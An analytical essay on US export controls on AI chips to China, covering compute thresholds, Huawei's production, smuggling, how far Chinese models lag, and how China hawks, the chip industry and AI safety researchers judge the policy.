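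A more immediate problem for rules that use 10^26 as a threshold is that most of the Claude models of 2026 fall below it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that threshold to decide which models count as frontier models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 10^25. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule used the same number for its control on model weights, so that control would have missed most of these models too if it had survived. The chip controls do not have this problem, because they depend on the chip's speed, not on what anyone trains on it.

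The word "most" allows for exceptions, however. In a reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. He guesses that Fable 5 used about three times that.

### Can China make enough chips itself?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, the research firm SemiAnalysis, which models production from the supply of parts, estimated about 800,000. Part of the difference comes from processor parts that TSMC made for Sophgo, which SemiAnalysis believes Huawei was still using up. Huawei got those parts because of an enforcement failure, so they are little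 evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

Chris McGuire compared total computing power instead of chip counts in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire multiplied generous estimates of Huawei's production by the speed of each chip and found that Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire helped design the controls and wants them to look successful, but the projected decline comes largely from Huawei's own published plans, in which the main new chip for 2026 has less raw speed than the one before it.

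Memory may be an even tighter limit than processors. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which the December 2024 package barred foreign makers from selling to China. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese company CXMT to make around two million stacks in 2026:

2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000 chips

Huawei seems to be short of production capacity, not customers, which undercuts the argument that selling older Nvidia chips to China would weaken the company.

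The equipment chokepoint is holding only for the most advanced machines. China still has no commercial extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so. China still buys large quantities of older equipment. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Faisal.

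Comparing Huawei with Nvidia overstates China's shortage, because Nvidia supplies the whole world and China also uses imported chips and chips from other Chinese makers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. The data covered only a small part of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have become more secretive about their clusters.

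### Smuggling and rental

In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia itself had obeyed the rules.

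Nobody knows how many restricted chips are smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, gave a central estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The range is so wide because they worked from public evidence and had to guess at the shipments nobody caught. In July 2025 the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Confirmed cases are much smaller. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

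If the central estimate for 2024 is about right, smugglers brought in more than four times the 32,500 chips in the training example above. But the chips would have arrived in small lots for many buyers, which makes a single large cluster harder to assemble and hide.

Renting overseas chips was easier, and it was generally legal until November 2026. It was also important to Chinese developers. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

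Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. US authorities also suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would be a crime. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement that ABC News reported. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and Commerce agents inspected its sites with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia. In mid-November 2026 the US government still referred to criminal conduct that "may have occurred", so the diversion remains an allegation.

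Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the delay was due more to diplomacy than to any difficulty in finding the chips, and tracking devices would not have prevented it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined scores from many benchmarks into one index and measured how long Chinese models took to match each American advance. In January 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* instead used people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent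 in February 2025. Both measures suggest that the gap narrowed in the first years of the controls, and neither shows it growing to years.

Comparing public models can understate the gap. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best unreleased model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for its best public one. Chinese developers can also catch up by distillation, training their models on the answers of American ones, which takes far less compute than making the same advances independently.

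A simple calculation gives an idea of how much delay a chip shortage should cause. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the compute needed to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer with a tenth of its rival's training compute can match the rival's current model once efficiency has improved tenfold:

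delay = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain) = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months

The estimate assumes that the poorer developer's compute stays fixed, that it gets each new method as soon as everyone else does, and that new methods help small and large training runs equally. The estimate is also very sensitive to the yearly gain.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Delay from a tenfold shortfall |
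|---|---|---|
| 3× | An earlier study of training from 2012 to 2023 | 25 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 15 months |
| 16× | Low end of the catch-up estimate | 10 months |
| 60× | High end of the catch-up estimate | 7 months |

The catch-up figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute up to that date. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version objects that some of the starting points are wasteful models, such as Grok 3, so anyone catching up with them looks efficient. This is a good objection to using the figures to measure the best labs' progress, but the catch-up rate may still be the relevant one for China's delay, since a follower can copy what has worked and skip the failures.

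The real delay could also be shorter if the follower's compute grows. If it doubles every year while efficiency improves sixfold, the combined gain is twelvefold and the delay drops to about 11 months. The delay could be longer if leading labs keep their methods secret, or if a shortage of chips for experiments slows the follower's own research. At a sixfold yearly gain, the seven-month lag Epoch observed corresponds to a compute shortfall of only about 2.8 times. Either Chinese labs have had more compute for their main training runs than national totals imply, or they have been catching up faster than sixfold a year.

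### What China would have built otherwise

None of these figures measures the effect of the controls, because no one can observe the models China would have built without them. The period before October 2022 is a poor baseline, because ChatGPT appeared nearly eight weeks after the first rules and changed how much every large technology company spent on AI, in China and elsewhere.

The early controls also had too many gaps to test whether restricting compute works. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023, so its success shows little about how China would do without good chips. The controls cut China's supply of chips, but they also gave Beijing more reason to subsidize Huawei and developers more reason to economize on compute.

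Nvidia's lost sales give a rough idea of how much hardware China has gone without. At the latest quarter's rate, Nvidia sells China about $10 billion worth of chips a year, compared with the $50 billion market it would like to supply. China replaced some of the $40 billion difference with Huawei chips, smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, and Beijing might have blocked some of the purchases anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has long lobbied to sell there, also has good reason to describe the market as large.

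## How do China hawks, the chip industry and AI safety researchers judge it?

China hawks think the directorate chose the right target but issued its rules slowly and left large gaps in them. Chip companies think the controls cost them sales and gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Some AI safety researchers value the controls for showing that governments can measure and restrict compute, while others think the policy encouraged a race that makes AI more dangerous.

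Most critics judge the Biden administration as a whole and don't separate the directorate's strategy from the Commerce Department's drafting and licensing. The Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) did separate them in a report on Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. The committee wrote that the Trump and Biden White Houses had "rightly begun exerting more control" over the bureau, and that licensing officials "cannot see themselves as the voice of business". House Republicans therefore sided with the NSC in its quarrel with Commerce. After Trump cut the NSC staff in 2025, a former official told The Wire China that the move was like building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

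### China hawks: the right policy, full of gaps

The hawks' best evidence is China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. In 2024 the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers legally sold China $38 billion worth, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to Quartz's account of *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025), a bipartisan report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

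Chris McGuire, the directorate's former deputy head, endorses that report in full. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) said the equipment controls were working, but "not well enough". He noted that from 2022 to 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. In 2024, China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines, 70 percent of the company's worldwide total. These machines are less advanced than the extreme ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy, but China could not make advanced chips without them.

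McGuire says the administration chose to restrict selected tools and factories when it could have imposed a much broader ban. He now wants to restrict all equipment that handles 300-millimeter wafers, the size that advanced chips require, and to end the allies' exemption until they match American rules. He is partly criticizing his own work, which makes the criticism more credible. He still credits the controls with widening the gap between China's best factories and the industry leaders, from two generations in 2019 to three.

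Other Biden officials are prouder of the deals with allies. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public event, Ben Buchanan predicted that the team would be proudest of its cooperation with allies. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, told The Wire China in 2026 that the allies' rules came "close to parity" with American ones. The sales figures make that hard to accept. Estevez also argues that imposing American rules on allies would give up the chance to negotiate, though he adds that some governments preferred to have the rules imposed because they could then blame Washington for the lost sales.

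The same disagreement comes up over subsidiaries. BIS listed restricted companies one by one, so an unlisted affiliate could often buy what its parent could not. McGuire says some of Huawei's unlisted factories stand across the street from listed ones. Estevez considered covering majority-owned subsidiaries automatically but decided against it, because exporters would struggle to trace ownership and some affiliates were harmless customers. He thought BIS could research the affiliates itself. McGuire counters that no list can keep up with how fast China builds and how complicated its corporate structures are.

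The Trump administration announced the automatic rule in 2025, then shelved it when Beijing threatened retaliation. David Feith, who briefly held the NSC technology post under Trump, criticized that retreat in Senate testimony. He also complained in *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that BIS was on course to add fewer companies to its list in 2026 than in any year of the past decade. The hawks' complaints about gaps therefore apply to Trump as well as Biden.

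BIS had about 175 enforcement officers, which Estevez concedes was too few to stop smuggling through third countries. Congress shares the blame for the staffing, since both administrations asked it for more money. Estevez thinks smuggling is too small to matter much, "a little drip here, a little drip there". But Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and even the low end is more than Estevez's description suggests.

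### Was it too slow?

Tarun Chhabra, who led the directorate, told a Senate subcommittee that the administration's action was not "decisive or rapid enough" (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He also said the work with allies had failed to prevent stockpiling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* (2025). Chhabra was speaking for Anthropic, his new employer, and did not say who had caused the delay. Since Treasury and Commerce had resisted his office's plan, his criticism may be aimed mostly at them.

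Jon Finer, Biden's deputy national security adviser, was more satisfied. He told a House committee that the controls had aimed to maintain America's technological advantage and in some areas increase it, and that he believed they had succeeded (Finer, 2026). Chhabra defends them by asking where China would be if it had the chips as well as the engineers and the electricity, which is the right question, though nobody can answer it directly.

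Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo seemed to disown the policy in December 2024, when she called the controls "speed bumps" and said that trying to hold China back was a "fool's errand". Estevez interprets her more mildly. He thinks controls delay China until it can make an equivalent product, and are wasted if the United States does not use the delay to advance. Chhabra also thinks China will eventually build its own chips. He and Commerce disagreed mainly about how valuable the delay was.

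Hawks are more united against selling the H200 than on Biden's record. In his testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Foundation for Defense of Democracies, 2026), Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, credited Trump with starting the controls and Biden with expanding them, but called the H200 decision "disastrous". Feith supports the China controls but says Trump stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule "for some good reasons". The two positions are compatible because the Diffusion Rule also restricted countries that are not rivals.

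### The chip industry: lost sales and a self-reliant China

Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. The industry's larger worry is about research. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* describes a possible "death spiral", in which lost sales leave less money for research and investment, products get worse, and companies lose more sales. In 2022 China bought 31.4 percent of the world's chips, and American companies supplied 53.4 percent of those:

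0.314 × 0.534 ≈ 0.168

So American sales to China made up about 17 percent of the world market, which is a lot to put at risk.

Economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts have made the most careful measurement of the cost to suppliers. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), Crosignani, Han and colleagues used supply chain records to find the American suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS had added to its restricted lists. They then compared each supplier's share price with what standard market models would predict, from 10 days before BIS announced a listing to 20 days after. The sample covers 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

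The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than the models predicted, costing the average supplier $857 million in market value and all of them together about $130 billion. Compared with similar exporters, the suppliers also lost revenue, profits and jobs. They dropped some Chinese customers that were not on any list, and three years later they had not replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

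These costs are real, but most did not come from the directorate's policy. The study measures the effects of adding companies to export control lists, including Huawei and SMIC under Trump, and its share price data end in the year the chip controls began. So CEPA, a Washington think tank, was wrong to present the $130 billion as the cost of the "new controls". Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in capital spending, which CSIS treats as evidence against a death spiral. This evidence is only partial, because capital spending pays for buildings and machines, and the industry also worries about research budgets.

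*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that often takes the industry's side, estimates that American chip sales would initially fall by $77 billion if the industry lost the Chinese market completely. This worst case goes well beyond the actual controls. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $130 billion two years later. It would presumably have earned more with full access to China, but it has still had plenty of money for research. Toolmakers have more reason to worry, since China accounts for around 40 percent of every major toolmaker's revenue, according to McGuire.

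Former officials firmly reject the charge that controls pushed China toward self-reliance. Estevez points out that Beijing published its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Feith lists industries, such as solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, that China came to dominate without comparable American controls. In a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra described China's pattern as "buy it until you can make it" and challenged anyone to name a sector where keeping China dependent had worked.

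This argument is convincing about what the Chinese government wanted but weaker on Chinese companies, which often preferred better foreign products. Crosignani and colleagues found that companies on the lists replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones. By McGuire's own figures, Chinese toolmakers had only 14 percent of their home market in 2023, but their share had more than doubled since 2020. American restrictions probably caused some of that growth, though many of them date from Trump's first term.

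### The AI Diffusion Rule

The industry objected most strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Nvidia called it misguided and said the administration had drafted it in secret. Oracle's Ken Glueck predicted that it would be among the most destructive rules ever for American technology companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association criticized Biden for rushing out such a large change days before leaving office, without properly consulting the companies.

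David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected on principle to making companies ask Washington for permission "to sell GPUs anywhere in the world", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media watchdog. He said Anthropic supports such a system, which he called "excessively heavy-handed".

Estevez, whose agency issued the rule, replies that approved companies in countries with an American agreement could have bought more chips than they needed if they met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and remote access. But he also says he "wasn't a big fan" of parts of the rule. The industry had a stronger case here than on China, since the rule burdened customers in friendly countries to address risks that existed in only some of them.

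### AI developers against chipmakers, and against each other

Companies that build AI models buy chips and compete with Chinese developers, so they have less reason than Nvidia to want sales to China. Anthropic backed the Diffusion Rule in April 2025 and asked for tighter limits on small orders. It cited smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales".

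OpenAI also supported strict controls in 2025 but has since gone quiet, congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) notes that Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. One lobbyist instead explained the silence by saying that nobody wanted to challenge Trump. Anthropic supports several of the chip bills in Congress, and in September it left a trade group that was trying to soften them. It also trains models on Amazon's chips, so antagonizing Nvidia is less risky for it than for many developers.

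### Safety researchers: a useful lever or a dangerous race?

The favorable case rests on chips being physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds to the chokepoint argument by noting that large clusters can be detected and their capacity counted. The October 2022 controls were the first large demonstration of compute regulation. The same paper warns that such powers could invade privacy and concentrate control, so someone can support compute regulation without supporting every use of it.

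Supporters also like NSM-25, which treated model testing and the theft of AI secrets as national security matters. Buchanan told CSIS that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to models before release. He said company staff wanted this because they knew little about biological weapons, which the government had studied for decades. He rejects the idea that safety slows progress, and compares AI to railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster.

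But the arrangement was voluntary and depended on who was president. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 compulsory assignments for government agencies in NSM-25 and no binding duties for companies. He thought the lack of duties for companies might help the safety provisions survive, but noted that Trump could revoke the memorandum at will. Trump did so in June 2026. NSC staff could not have passed a law, so Congress is at least as responsible as they are for the weak legal basis.

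The more basic objection is to treating AI as a race. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race defeats its own purpose. If superintelligent AI would give one country decisive military power, its rival has reason to attack before the system is finished, and the pressure to hurry makes losing control of it more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) adds in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that Americans began saying China was racing toward such a system when there was little evidence of it. The controls may therefore have helped create the competition their supporters feared.

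The directorate's defenders can point out that it also talked to China. In May 2024 Chhabra co-led the American delegation at the first US-China government talks on AI, in Geneva. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese side used the Geneva meeting to protest American technology restrictions, and the Biden team never held a second round. The controls probably made cooperation on safety harder, though they did not rule it out.

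Some people support the controls because they worry about AI risk. Clark (2025), testimony by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, says the United States must both win the AI race and deal with the technology's own dangers. A large lead over China could give American developers time to be careful, but it would not ease the competition among them.

The American Civil Liberties Union complained in October 2024 that NSM-25 left national security agencies to police themselves, and officials in those agencies could waive some of the safeguards. After Trump replaced it with NSPM-11, the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) defended Biden's list of banned and high-impact AI uses and said the new memorandum gives agencies little idea how to protect rights. It also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the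 privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

### Funding and later employment

Critics allege that a network of donors and AI companies shaped the policy from inside the government. The main facts come from the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026):

- CSET, the think tank where Chhabra, Buchanan and other officials had worked, received $97 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. That was nearly all its funding.
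- Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor along with his wife, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.
- Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought Buchanan into the White House under a law for borrowing outside experts. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it.

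Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026). The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, names two more former NSC staff members there, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee. The Daily Beast reported that Buchanan advises the company.

Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that borrowed experts were serving their organizations' funders and that large AI companies were using them to hold back competitors. Sacks pointed to the later jobs in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America. He had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to keep out rivals. Clark called the attack "perplexing", as reported in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said Anthropic and the administration agreed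 in many areas.

Buchanan says he followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He adds that Trump has hired AI experts under the same law. The *Examiner* accepts that donors often fund people who already agree with them. Buchanan and CSET published the case for using compute against China in 2020, before Anthropic existed, which also weakens the strongest version of the charge. The money did help people with these views develop them and reach the government. Chhabra's current job is a good reason to discount his praise for the controls, and his criticism that the Biden administration moved too slowly suits Anthropic's position just as well.

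### The facts in dispute

Much of the argument between hawks and the chip industry is about how much the controls have sped up China's development of its own chips and tools. Feith thinks the controls made little difference to Beijing's plans, while the industry thinks they gave Huawei and Chinese toolmakers customers those companies could not otherwise have won. Comparing Chinese suppliers' growth in restricted and unrestricted equipment would help settle this, though fear of future restrictions affects both.

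The camps also disagree about how soon AI will become powerful enough for a temporary lead to matter. Chhabra said in September 2025 that he expected "transformative capabilities" within three years. McGuire cites an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China needs 10 to 15 years to match the company's best machines. If both are right, the controls will preserve the American lead until such AI arrives, even if they speed up Chinese chipmaking. If it takes 20 years, China may have its own supply of advanced chips by then, and American companies will have given up a large market for much less benefit.

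AI safety researchers disagree about how American developers will use their lead over China. Those who favor the export controls expect developers to spend some of the extra time on testing and security, and doubt that Beijing would have accepted serious limits on AI in exchange for chips. Those who oppose the controls expect developers to keep racing each other, and think Washington gave up a chance of agreement before finding out what China would accept.
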